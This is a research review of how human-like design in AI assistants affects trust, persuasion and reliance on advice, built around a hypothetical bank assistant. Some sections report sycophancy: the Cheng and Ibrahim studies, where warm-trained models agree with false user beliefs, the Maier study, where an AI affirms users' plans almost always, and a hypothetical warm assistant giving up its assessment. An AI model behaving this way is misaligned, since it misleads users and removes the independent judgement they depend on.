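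Later meta-analyses have found a clearer link. In the one on AI assistants, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.28 between anthropomorphism and trust, the weakest of the seven factors they examined. The correlations with trust were 0.43 for product performance, 0.44 for social presence and 0.45 for social influence, meaning other people's opinions. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) pooled 62 studies of 18,878 people and found a moderate positive correlation between human-like features and trust. *Bridging the trust gap* (Gupta and Chauhan, 2026), a meta-analysis of 40 publications on chatbots, also found a positive link.

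These pools do not independently confirm each other. Two of them collected English-language research on chatbots up to 2024, so they probably share many studies. If those studies have a common fault, such as measuring human-likeness and trust on the same questionnaire, it affects all the averages.

The pooled averages differ partly because people use the machines for different things. Zhang and colleagues found that anthropomorphism correlated with trust at 0.35 when people used an assistant for pleasure or at home, but at only 0.16 when they used it for practical purposes such as finance or healthcare. Performance correlated with trust at 0.29 for pleasure or home use and 0.58 for practical use. These results fit Sundar's suggestion that social presence helps most with emotional content. But judging by the heterogeneity figures, only 11 correlations went into the overall average of 0.28,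 so each group contained just a few.

Whether people use the AI at work may also matter. Zhou and colleagues found that human-like features in general, and appearance in particular, were less strongly linked to trust inside organisations than outside them, while a human-like voice was more strongly linked. If that holds in a bank, Anna's photograph would raise trust less for a loan officer than for a customer at home, and giving Anna a voice might raise it more for the loan officer.

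The pooled studies conflict on other points. Zhou and colleagues found a stronger link between human-likeness and trust for machines without bodies, whereas in the service-robot pool the link was much stronger for physical robots (0.45) than for others (0.10). Zhang and colleagues compared Eastern and Western cultures, as did Gupta and Chauhan. Both found that human-likeness was more strongly linked with trust in the East (0.35 against 0.18 in Zhang and colleagues' figures). But Zhang and colleagues found the link between usefulness and trust far stronger in the East, while Gupta and Chauhan found it stronger in the West.

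The cultural difference they agree on also seems to conflict with the experiment across countries, in which some human-like features lowered stated trust in Japan. But the "Eastern" category in Zhang and colleagues' analysis includes China, India and Japan, so the group's average could be high even if the effect in one country is negative.

Differences in method matter as well. Studies often report a regression coefficient, β, instead of a correlation, *r*. Zhang and colleagues converted positive coefficients with this formula:

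*r* = 0.98β + 0.05

A coefficient of zero therefore enters the pool as a correlation of 0.05, and one of 0.10 as about 0.15. That could noticeably change an average of only 0.28, or 0.16 for practical uses. Blut and colleagues also converted coefficients, and corrected their correlations upwards for unreliable questionnaires, but still found a lower average for trust.

In their pooled analysis, Blut and colleagues treat social presence, the sense of being in someone's company, as a result of finding a machine human, whereas Gupta and Chauhan treat it as a cause, alongside empathetic replies and intelligence. Both orders are plausible, since a sense of company might well lead someone to describe a chatbot as human. Correlations between questionnaire answers can't show which comes first.

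Zhou and colleagues' result is the strongest challenge to the estimate of 0.07 for Anna. They found a moderate correlation, several times larger than 0.07, between trust and human-like features rather than overall impressions. If researchers assigned those features at random, the features must affect trust by routes other than perceived human-likeness. But the correlation has the same weaknesses as the others if it relies on users' ratings of how human a voice or personality seemed. Pooling only the randomised experiments, and reporting trust separately from intention to use, would show which is the case.

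Some meta-analyses compare machines with human staff instead. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026) summarizes two of these, which found that customers react more negatively to automated agents than to people, though the gap is smaller than researchers had assumed. These findings don't show that making a machine resemble a person improves customers' reactions. Customers may prefer human staff because staff can make exceptions and answer for their mistakes, and adding a photograph doesn't enable a machine to do either.

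### Language models

Most of the pooled research predates chatbots based on large language models. Blut and colleagues finished collecting studies before ChatGPT existed. Zhang and colleagues included "generative AI" among their search terms and searched up to July 2024, but did not report results for generative AI separately from those for older assistants.

*Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption* (Santini, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 30 studies with more than 14,000 respondents from 16 countries. It covers usefulness, ease of use, enjoyment, credibility and social influence, but leaves out how human ChatGPT seemed because too few of the studies had measured it. Nobody has yet produced a pooled estimate of how perceived human-likeness relates to trust in language models specifically.

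An experiment with language models is a reason to be careful with any such estimate. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people took part in more than 2,000 interactions with chatbots that differed in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth and cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels, as opposed to sharing the feeling) predicted both perceived human-likeness and trust. Competence predicted trust but not perceived human-likeness.

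This would produce a correlation between human-likeness and trust even if neither affected the other. If warmth correlates at 0.5 with each of them and nothing else connects the two, they will correlate with each other at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is between the averages of 0.19 and 0.28 in the two pools that give figures. The correlation would also vary between studies just because researchers chose different chatbots. If the chatbots differed mostly in warmth, human-likeness and trust would rise together, but if they differed mostly in competence, trust would vary while human-likeness stayed much the same.

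A bank could distinguish between these explanations by adding a sentence to the printed line: "Income fell while the applicant was caring for a parent, so this score may be too harsh." This would show understanding of the applicant's situation without a name, a face or the word "I". If officers trusted this version as much as the same explanation from Anna, her name and photograph would not be increasing their trust.

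## Whether a human-like AI is more persuasive

The sentence about an applicant who was caring for a parent gives the officer a reason to doubt the score. Anna's name and photograph might also change the officer's opinion of the applicant, even though they don't give a reason for anything. Two closely related theories in psychology describe how that could happen.

### Arguments and cues

In the *elaboration likelihood model*, people can be persuaded by thinking carefully about the arguments (the central route) or by superficial cues, such as how attractive the speaker is (the peripheral route). Changes of mind tend to last when they come through the central route and to be temporary when they come through the peripheral one. The *heuristic-systematic model* makes a similar distinction but allows people to do both at once. *The Role of Social Presence in Interactive Agent-Based Persuasion*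 (Skalski and Tamborini, 2007) uses this second model to explain how an appealing speaker can add to the effect of a good argument, while an unappealing one can work against it.

A name, a face and a friendly tone are mostly cues, so they should matter most when people don't care enough about a question to think it through, don't know enough to judge the arguments, or can't check the claims. (The health assistant Aida's false claims stayed on the screen for about eight seconds, which gave people little chance to weigh them.) None of these conditions applies to an experienced officer with a mortgage file open. But the same officer, approving small overdrafts late on a Friday, might accept Anna's view because Anna seems sensible. A customer who asks Anna whether interest rates will rise may care a great deal about the answer but have little to go on except Anna's manner.

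A human-like manner could also affect how people respond to the arguments. If a sense of company makes people pay more attention to a message, good arguments should become more persuasive and bad ones less so. "I'd turn this one down", given without a reason, might then be less persuasive coming from Anna than as a printed line that nobody thinks about. The theories don't predict that human-likeness always helps, so a good test would vary the strength of the arguments as well as the design.

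### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

People cite three kinds of experiment as evidence that human-likeness makes AI persuasive:

- Some compare a human-like AI with a plain one, and participants know that both are software.
- Some vary what people believe about the source. Everyone deals with the same thing, but some think that a person is behind it and others that a computer is.
- Some compare an AI with an actual person.

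Only studies that compare a human-like AI with a plain one test the claim about Anna, because the bank isn't choosing between Anna and a human colleague, and it doesn't plan to tell its officers that Anna is a real person.

*Avatars Versus Agents* (Fox, Ahn and colleagues, 2015) pooled 32 studies and found that a virtual character had more influence on people who believed that a human controlled it than on people who believed that a computer did. This result may not apply to software that only looks human, because people who think a person is there may expect that person to judge them, remember them or take offence. A photograph on a piece of software creates no such expectation unless it fools the user. If Anna's design did lead customers to think that a member of staff was typing, the result would apply, but the bank's extra influence would depend on a false belief, and the bank could lose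 it when customers found out.

Studies comparing machines with real people have had mixed results. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 327 studies, found that customers could be sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms but valued their performance. *The Effect of Embodied Agents within the User Interface* (Khan, 2011) describes an experiment by Zanbaka and colleagues in which virtual speakers changed attitudes as much as human speakers did. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reviews earlier work in which GPT-4 was better than human opponents at changing political opinions when it had personal details about its audience. When a machine is more persuasive than people, it is probably because it can produce relevant facts faster, since resembling a person can hardly give it an advantage over real people.

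### Faces, voices and conversation

*A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism…* compares interfaces with and without a human-like figure. Adding a face explained about 2.5% of the variation in results, equivalent to a correlation of 0.16 or a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. The effects were larger on people's ratings than on their behaviour. The results cover users' experiences in general, so the effect on persuasion alone could be larger or smaller.

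To study persuasion itself, Skalski and Tamborini showed 125 students a life-size animated woman called Cardia, which gave a talk on the importance of blood pressure. Half of the students could tell Cardia what order to cover five topics in, and Cardia once asked them to repeat a choice, as if it had misheard. The other half heard the same information in a fixed order. The students thought a computer controlled Cardia, but a researcher behind the screen chose its responses. Cardia also had an attractive and an unattractive version.

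Students who could talk to Cardia found it more interactive, and those who found it more interactive felt more social presence. More social presence went with more careful attention to the message, which went with a more favourable attitude towards looking after one's blood pressure. Skalski and Tamborini conclude that interactivity can influence attitudes through this chain. Multiplying its four links gives the size of the influence:

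0.54 × 0.71 × 0.32 × 0.29 ≈ 0.04

Another path, through favourable thoughts about Cardia, would add about 0.02, but its last link could be due to chance. In simple correlations, attitude correlated at 0.07 with whether students could talk to Cardia and at 0.02 with social presence, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. So the experiment doesn't establish that the interactive Cardia changed more minds than the other version. The students already thought blood pressure was important, which left little room for change. Interactivity is also a poor proxy for human-likeness, since a ticket machine also lets people choose the order of things.

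Cardia's looks may have had more effect on what students did. At the end, they could sign up for what they thought was a real blood pressure test, and 42% did. The correlation between signing up and Cardia's attractiveness was 0.19, which implies that about 51% signed up after seeing the attractive version and 32% after seeing the unattractive one. But attractiveness made no difference to attitudes, and it did not significantly predict signing up once Skalski and Tamborini controlled for their other measures.

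Khan found a clearer effect of attractiveness using a version of Nass and colleagues' desert survival task in which a talking female figure gave the advice. An attractive figure persuaded people more than an unattractive one. In a separate experiment, people chatted freely with similar figures. About 20% of their comments to the attractive figures were positive and 6% negative, compared with 2% and 22% for the unattractive ones.

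Both of Khan's figures had a human face and voice, so the result shows that looks matter among human-like advisers, but not whether a human-like adviser is more persuasive than a plain one. The figures were also all female, and the participants were all aged 18 to 35. For the bank, which photograph it uses might matter more than whether it uses one.

Inie and colleagues cite research in which more lifelike machines were more persuasive. They also describe an experiment in which children aged seven to nine tended to repeat the wrong answers that a group of robots gave to a simple visual task. This is evidence that robots can influence children, but it doesn't show whether the robots' appearance mattered or only their unanimity. Testing that would require showing children the same wrong answers on a screen.

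### When a social machine provokes resistance

Advice can also backfire. *Reactance* is the resentment people feel when someone seems to restrict their freedom to choose, and it can lead them to do the opposite of what they are told. In an online experiment, people read advice on saving energy when using a washing machine. They felt more reactance when the advice came with a still picture or film clip of a robot than when it was text alone.

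*The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance and compliance* (2018) describes a laboratory experiment that compared an artificial agent that was not a robot, a robot with a human-like face that spoke and blinked, and a robot that also moved its head, changed its facial expression and spoke with feeling. The results suggest that a robot with more social cues causes more reactance, especially among people who feel involved in the task.

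This makes sense if people resent pressure only from something that seems capable of applying it. An officer may take "Recommendation: decline" as information, but "I'd turn this one down" as a colleague telling them how to do their job. The effect of involvement is a particular problem for the claim, because the two-route theories imply that cues do least to persuade people who are involved, and social cues provoked the most reactance in those same people. A human-like design would then be least likely to persuade an officer who takes the decision seriously, and most likely to provoke reactance.

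People often follow advice they resent, so feeling reactance doesn't mean they will reject a recommendation. Controlling language also increases reactance. A softer suggestion, such as "You may want to look at the income figures again", might cause none, even with Anna's photograph beside it.

### What makes language models persuasive

In the largest study of persuasion by language models, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how far conversations with different models changed the political attitudes of about 77,000 people on a 100-point scale. Models instructed to use information moved attitudes by 10.6 points, 27% more than the roughly 8.3 points for models given a basic instruction.

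The density of information in a model's messages explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions, and 75% among models that had only their developers' own training. Tailoring messages to the individual had some effect, but much less than using larger models or training them for persuasion.

The other 56% includes chance, the quality of the arguments and everything else that differed between conditions, so it is not a measure of manner. The 44% does not necessarily reflect the central route either, because a reader may examine each fact or may just be impressed that there are so many. Yazan and colleagues note that inaccurate claims can persuade as well as accurate ones, which suggests that many people do not check them. Even so, people seem to be impressed by the amount of information, which a model can supply without a name or a face.

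Research on personalisation shows how easily a feature can be wrongly credited with making a chatbot persuasive. Yazan and colleagues describe a series of experiments on voters by Lin and others. In the first three, every chatbot tailored its answers to the voter, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. The fourth included a group whose chatbot did not tailor its answers, and there was no significant difference in persuasion between the tailored and untailored chatbots. An experiment in which every chatbot is friendly would have the same weakness, because an unfriendly one might persuade people just as well.

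### A friendly tone and personal references

Yazan and colleagues included a plain version in their own experiment, with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about Harborview, an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

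The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone, but its manner varied in two ways. It was either warm, praising the user's questions ("Great question") and adding emojis, or neutral, doing neither. It also either used *contextualisation* or did not, which meant mentioning the user's job, studies or hobbies and explaining its points with analogies from them. For example, a nurse might read about flood sensors in terms of monitoring a patient. Each participant got one of the four combinations.

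The most persuasive assistant was the neutral one that made no personal references. Adding warmth alone made the fall in confidence in the experts 7.2 points smaller, and adding personal references alone made it 7.1 points smaller. With both, the fall was 3.6 points smaller than with the plain version, a difference that could be due to chance. These cues should have mattered a lot here, because participants knew nothing about Harborview, couldn't check the claims and had no personal stake in the outcome.

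Neither feature detectably changed trust. Among people with equal emotional trust in Anna, those who thought the assistant more competent moved further away from the experts. But when people thought it equally competent, those with more emotional trust moved less. If emotional trust caused this difference, a design that increased emotional trust in Anna without making Anna seem more competent would make Anna less persuasive. However, participants rated their trust after deciding, so their decisions may have influenced their ratings.

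The assistant's manner made no detectable difference to decisions either. Depending on the version, 54% to 60% of the people who first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who first rejected it switched to approval. Every participant talked to some version of the assistant, so we can't tell how many would have changed their minds just from being asked twice, but those changes would probably have been less one-sided. The decisions are a fairly weak measure of reliance on the assistant, because the budget was imaginary and the assistant argued that it was too high without telling anyone to reject it.

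Yazan and colleagues' experiment suggests that neither warmth nor personal references gave the assistant a large advantage, even in conditions that favoured cues. It does not establish that warmth makes AI less persuasive. The estimated effects of both features were smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, and significant results in that situation tend to be overestimates. The effects also stopped being significant after adjustment for the length and readability of the answers.

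Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations, none of which they tested. Praise may have looked like an attempt to win people over. Emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, and the analogies may have diluted the arguments with words unrelated to the budget. These explanations don't account for why the two features did better together than apart. Personal references may have seemed odd in a neutral voice but natural in a friendly one, which would fit other research that found artificial agents more persuasive when their social cues were consistent.

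Warmth also differs from human-likeness, since people can be cold and an automatic birthday message can be warm without seeming human. Yazan and colleagues measured how warm the assistant seemed, but not how human it seemed. Participants rated even the neutral version 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, so the experiment compared a fairly warm assistant with a warmer one. It didn't test a bare line like "Recommendation: decline", which might have done better or worse than either.

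### Friendliness and agreement

A friendly system may also tend to agree with its user, which affects the content of its answers. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter people too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied agreement and friendliness separately in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, making it one of the more useful experiments on this question.

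In one study, 804 people each read one of four stories about a quarrel, taken from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants imagined they were the writer and read an AI's reply. The reply either took the writer's side or did not, and it sounded either like a machine or like a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you".

People whose AI took their side rated themselves about 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about 1.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. A friendly tone had no detectable effect on either judgement.

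In a further experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either agreed with them or was instructed to treat their behaviour as unreasonable. Again, people whose chatbot agreed felt more in the right (by 1 point) and were less willing to make amends (by 0.5). Some of this difference may come from the other chatbot's objections rather than from the agreement.

Tone did affect *moral trust*, the belief that the AI is honest and means well. When the AI disagreed with the writer, a friendly tone raised moral trust by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 7. When it agreed, the coefficients imply that a friendly tone lowered moral trust by about 0.2 points. People may take warmth as a sign of good faith when the AI criticizes them and as further flattery when it agrees with them, though Cheng and colleagues did not test this. Tone changed trust without changing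 what people believed about the quarrel, so a gain in trust can't be counted as a gain in persuasion.

### When warmth changes the answer

Cheng and colleagues could separate tone from agreement because they wrote the replies in advance, but developers who train a model to be friendly may not be able to separate the two. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer, while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five language models on the resulting conversations. They compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

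The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average than the original models. (The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four sets of questions range from 4.9 to 8.6.) The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees.

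Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process itself probably did not cause the warm models' problems. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. They seem to have kept most of their abilities but become less likely to contradict people. All five models date from 2024, and developers may since have found ways to make a model warm without this effect.

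The experiment measured models, not their users, so it doesn't show that anyone believed the wrong answers. It does show a way human-like design could affect beliefs. Most persuasion experiments would miss this effect because they keep the arguments the same in every version. Suppose a tired officer types "Long day. I think this one's fine, don't you?" A warm Anna may be more likely to drop its own assessment of the applicant and agree. If it does, the officer will become more confident in a view they already held, and the bank will lose the second opinion it paid for.

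## Whether people follow a human-like AI's recommendations

When a loan officer approves a loan that a warm AI named Anna recommended, the bank's records will show that the officer followed the recommendation, but not whether Anna changed the officer's mind or agreed with a decision already made. To tell these cases apart, researchers often ask people to decide, show them the advice and then ask them to decide again.

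### Measuring what people do with advice

For numerical judgements, a common measure is *weight on advice*:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an officer values a borrower's house at £100,000, Anna values it at £140,000, and the officer settles on £120,000. The officer has moved £20,000 of the £40,000 difference towards Anna's figure, so the weight on advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, 1 means the officer adopted it completely, and a negative weight means the officer moved away from it.

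The measure works badly when the advice is close to the first estimate. If Anna says 101 and the officer goes up to 105 after another look at the photographs, the weight is 5, although Anna probably had little to do with the change. If Anna says exactly 100, the same as the officer's first estimate, the formula divides by zero. The advice therefore has to differ clearly from people's first estimates. Nass and colleagues ensured this in their desert experiment by deriving the computer's ranking from each student's own.

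For yes-or-no decisions, researchers use the *agreement rate*, the share of final decisions that match the recommendation, and the *switching rate*, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to match it. If an officer's first decision matches Anna's on 80 of 100 applications, and the officer switches on 5 of the other 20, the agreement rate is 85% and the switching rate is 25%. The agreement rate overstates Anna's influence because the officer would have reached 80 of those 85 decisions alone.

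Agreement rates are more informative when researchers randomly assign people to a human-like or a plain version of an AI and both versions give the same advice. Both groups would then agree with the advice by coincidence equally often, so a difference between them would be due to the human-like design.

Researchers can calculate a switching rate without knowing the correct answer, so Yazan and colleagues could use one for their invented flood barrier. For the same reason, the rate can't show whether people were right to switch. To measure overreliance, researchers have to know the correct answers and include some advice that is wrong.

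### When following more advice makes decisions worse

Imagine that the bank tests both versions of its system on 100 old applications for which it knows the right decision. Each application has only two options, approve or decline, and both versions recommend the right one in 70 cases. The officers respond like this:

| | Plain version | Human-like version |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 70) | 65 | 68 |
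| Wrong recommendations followed (of 30) | 15 | 25 |
| All recommendations followed | 80 | 93 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 73 |

Because there are only two options, an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision. Officers with the plain version get 80 cases right, 65 by following the advice and 15 by rejecting it. Officers with the human-like version get 73 right, 68 by following and only 5 by rejecting. They follow 93 recommendations instead of 80, but 10 of the 13 extra ones are wrong. A bank that counted only how often officers followed the advice would mistake this for a success. Officers who followed every recommendation would get 70 cases right, so those using the human-like version get only 3 more right by using their own judgment.

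The same behaviour could improve decisions if the system were more accurate. Suppose it is right in 95 of 100 cases, and officers follow right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before. They would get about 91 cases right with the plain version and 93 with the human-like one, because there would be few wrong recommendations to catch. With these invented rates, the human-like version does better once the system is right more than about 89% of the time. So an experiment that finds people follow a human-like AI more often doesn't show whether the design helped or harmed them unless it also reports accuracy.

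### Chatbots that recommend investments

Several experiments have varied how human robo-advisers, which are programs that recommend investments, seem to users. Banks already give such programs human touches, such as the name Erica for Bank of America's. Back and Morana note that earlier studies conflict, with some finding that a name makes a robo-adviser less credible and others that social design raises trust.

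*The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Investment Decision-Making with Robo-Advisor Chatbots* (Morana, Gnewuch and colleagues, 2020) reported a laboratory experiment with 183 people. As Reani and colleagues describe it, the chatbots differed in their names, avatars and language. The design affected how much social presence people felt, and people who trusted the chatbot more were more likely to follow its recommendation. Social presence had no detectable direct effect on whether people followed the recommendation, but it had a positive indirect effect through trust.

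The result supports the idea that a sense of company leads people to follow advice only if it first leads them to trust the adviser.

The experiment doesn't establish that people followed the more human-like chatbots' recommendations more often. For example, if raising social presence by one standard deviation raised trust by 0.4 standard deviations, and raising trust by one standard deviation raised following by 0.3, the indirect effect would be 0.12. If social presence also had a direct effect of −0.10, perhaps because some people dislike having company while they think about money, the total effect would be only 0.02. With 183 people, the experiment would probably not have detected a direct effect that small. It also measured the "likeliness" of following a recommendation, which sounds closer to an intention than to reliance.

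Adam, Toutaoui and colleagues (2019), in *Investment Decisions with Robo-Advisors*, report an online experiment with 278 participants. Human-like wording and visuals raised social presence, which led to larger investments. Personalised anchors, which are figures in the recommendation that fit the individual investor, also raised social presence, but they increased investment directly as well. A bank that wanted customers to invest more might do as well by suggesting a personalised amount as by making its robo-advisor seem human.

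However, customers can invest more after receiving advice without following it. A customer who planned to invest £1,000, received a suggestion of £2,000 and invested £3,000 has a weight on advice of 2. The adviser influenced that customer, who still invested £1,000 more than it recommended.

People can also avoid asking for advice. Back and Morana studied the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Making the adviser human-like did not by itself reduce this bias. Investors who felt the adviser was social benefited indirectly, but the human-like features also made investors less inclined to ask for advice, which cancelled the benefit.

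Most experiments show the advice to everyone, so they would miss a difference in how often people choose to consult it. If officers consult the printed line on 80% of applications and follow it in 70% of those cases, it guides 56% of their decisions. If they consult Anna on only 60% of applications but follow her advice in 80% of those cases, she guides 48%. An experiment that required every officer to read the advice would make Anna look more influential.

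Some people may not ask because they are embarrassed, for example after losing money on a share. *Do anthropomorphic chatbots influence our financial decision making*, a summary of experiments on investment choices by the German market research institute NIM, reports that social presence had a positive effect by raising trust in the chatbot, but could also have a negative effect if users felt that the chatbot was observing them.

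NIM reached a more favourable conclusion about human-likeness in a much larger experiment. *Eye Contact with Robots* (2023) describes an online financial consultation with 4,500 people in the United States, meant to show how an adviser's appearance, behaviour and eye contact affect investment decisions. NIM's *How artificial attention shapes human intention* concludes that eye contact matters even with robots, and that more "human" advice may make consumers more willing to follow it.

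That is some evidence that people are more willing to follow an AI's recommendations when it seems human, but the effect could be small. An experiment that compared two halves of a sample of 4,500 could usually detect a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which would hardly change any individual's investments.

### Working with an agent over time

In a single consultation, people have little to judge an adviser by except its manner, but they can learn more by working with it repeatedly. *More Human-Likeness, More Trust?* (2019) reports an experiment in which people worked towards a shared goal with a computer, a virtual character or a human, and had to decide whether to take the agent's advice.

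People said they trusted the more human-like agents more, but they did not follow those agents' advice more often. Only the quality of the advice affected whether people followed it. If this holds for loans, officers might praise Anna in the bank's staff survey but follow its recommendations no more often than they would follow the printed line.

The result is what one would expect when people can see whether advice works. It may not apply when an officer has just started working with Anna, or when the outcome of a decision never becomes known, because the officer has had no chance to learn how good the advice is.

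Westby, Radke and colleagues (2023), in *Building Better Human-Agent Teams*, found something similar in groups. They gave a problem to twenty teams, each made up of at least three people and a voice-only agent, and varied how helpful the agent was and how human its voice sounded. The agent's helpfulness affected the team's performance, the team's trust in the agent and how intelligent the agent seemed. How human the voice sounded had no significant effect on any of these.

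The experiment had only twenty teams, or five for each combination of voice and helpfulness if split evenly, so it could have missed even a large effect of the voice. Because the effect of helpfulness was detectable in such a small sample, the experiment is better evidence that helpfulness matters a lot than that a human voice doesn't matter. Team performance also depends on much more than whether people took the agent's suggestions.

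*Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) compared a human adviser with an AI and a robot. Having the human adviser significantly raised trust (a standardised coefficient of 0.16, *p* = 0.01) but not reliance (0.12, *p* = 0.07). These effects are nearly the same size, and the difference between them could easily be chance, so they are weak evidence that human-likeness affects what people feel but not what they do. The waiting time had a far larger effect on trust (−0.73), so people seem to have cared much more about how long they waited than about who was advising them.

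### Robots that people obey

The best-known result on the other side comes from *Effects of Anthropomorphism and Accountability on Trust in Human Robot Interaction* (Natarajan and Gombolay, 2020), which varied several features of a robot in one experiment. Anthropomorphism was one of the strongest predictors of both trust and compliance, according to *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Compliance is behaviour, so this finding supports the whole claim more directly than a questionnaire could.

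However, a strong predictor may not be a cause if it measures how human a robot seemed to people rather than how human its makers designed it to be. Good advice could lead people both to follow a robot and to see it as more human.

Mao and colleagues' experiment shows that better work can be enough to make software seem more human. The 306 participants saw texts beside translations in a plain interface that had no avatar, voice or persona and stayed the same throughout. Some translations were easy to read, while others kept more of the original's content. When the original was a simple story, people rated the more faithful translations higher for quality. They also trusted the system behind those translations more and thought it was more intelligent and better able to understand, anticipate and plan.

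For simple stories, trust rose with the quality of the translation, but people's stated willingness to give the system personal information did not reliably change. Their trust apparently depended on what they were trusting the system to do, which is consistent with Mayer and colleagues' question "to do what?"

Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes* describes an experiment by Topoglu and colleagues, published in *Science Robotics*, on socially expressive robots. Expressiveness may backfire when a robot makes an error, because people may react to the error more as a social offence than as a technical fault. That reaction could keep people from relying too much on a robot that is often wrong, but it could also lead them to ignore one that is nearly always right.

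Apologising might help a robot keep people's cooperation, but the evidence is mixed. Esterwood and Robert (2022) reviewed the research in *Having The Right Attitude* and found three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it didn't, and one in which it made things worse. One of the three successes was an experiment by Natarajan and others in which robots gave people bad advice.

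### Voice and the word "I"

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of having a language model speak aloud and call itself "I". According to Reani and colleagues' summary, people who found the system more human thought its information was more accurate and saw less risk in the consequences if that information turned out to be wrong.

A follow-up study, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested 1,530 American adults aged 18 to 78. A simulated language model answered them in text alone or in text and speech, and referred to itself as "I" or "The system". According to the abstract published by Google Research, speech consistently made the model seem more human-like and more accurate across generations. The word "I" had no general effect.

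Anna's first-person speech may therefore matter less than the bank assumes, and adding a voice may matter more. Officers might think a spoken "Decline" is more accurate than the same word on a screen, even though the accuracy is the same.

This seems to conflict with NIM's finding that a voice made no difference and with Westby and colleagues' null result. Different comparisons may explain part of the conflict. Every team in the voice-agent experiment heard a voice, and only how human it sounded varied, while Cohn and colleagues compared speech with no speech. People who both read and hear an answer take it in twice, which could make it more convincing even in a robotic voice.

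Neither experiment by Cohn and colleagues shows that people act on what they hear. Accuracy ratings are closer to reliance than friendliness ratings are, because someone who thinks an answer is correct has a reason to use it. But a person can think a dosage is probably right and still check the leaflet. Participants in the 2026 study answered questions about checking information, and generations differed in which topics they were likely to check. Observing whether people who heard the answer actually checked less would be a better test of overreliance.

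### Advice from an AI and advice from a person

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, ran an experiment that measured both what people thought of an adviser and what they did with real money. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97. Before the draw, each participant had to decide how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision.

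Maier and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, discuss it with another participant, or decide without advice. Everyone knew which kind of adviser they had been assigned, and the researchers told them truthfully that the study involved no deception. People in the two advice groups stated a provisional amount, chatted, and then made their final decision. The final sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

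People rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human advisers (*d* = 0.92) and more rational (0.98), and they found its advice more convincing (0.91) and of higher quality (0.89). These effects are large, several times the size of any that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues or Reani and colleagues found by changing a chatbot's design.

Donations barely reflected this. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. Bayes factors favoured no difference between AI and human advice by about 5 to 1, and between human advice and none by about 6 to 1.

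The comparison between AI advice and no advice is less certain. The Bayes factor was only 2.4, which is weak evidence, and the data are consistent with the AI lowering the average donation by up to about £10 or raising it by up to about £1. The experiment therefore leaves open whether talking to an AI makes people somewhat less generous than deciding alone. It does show that people trusted the AI much more than a human adviser without a matching change in their behaviour.

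The gap probably arose because the AI and human advisers recommended similar amounts. When they suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. Two advisers who recommend the same thing will tend to produce the same decisions, even if people find one far more convincing. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to the same model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it accommodated the user.

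The AI also affirmed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never challenged a plan outright. If an adviser approves of a plan to give £20, the donation can't show whether the advice had any influence, because the person gives £20 whether they follow the advice or ignore it. The formula for weight on advice has the same problem, since it divides by zero when the advice matches the person's initial estimate.

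The formula would be more useful for people who received a suggestion that differed from the amount they had planned to give. Someone who planned to give £20, heard a suggestion of £37 and gave £25 would have a weight on advice of 5/17, or about 0.3. Comparing these weights for AI and human advisers would show whether people moved further towards suggestions from the kind of adviser they trusted more. The average donations can't show this, partly because only 64% of the AI advisers and 33% of the human ones suggested an amount.

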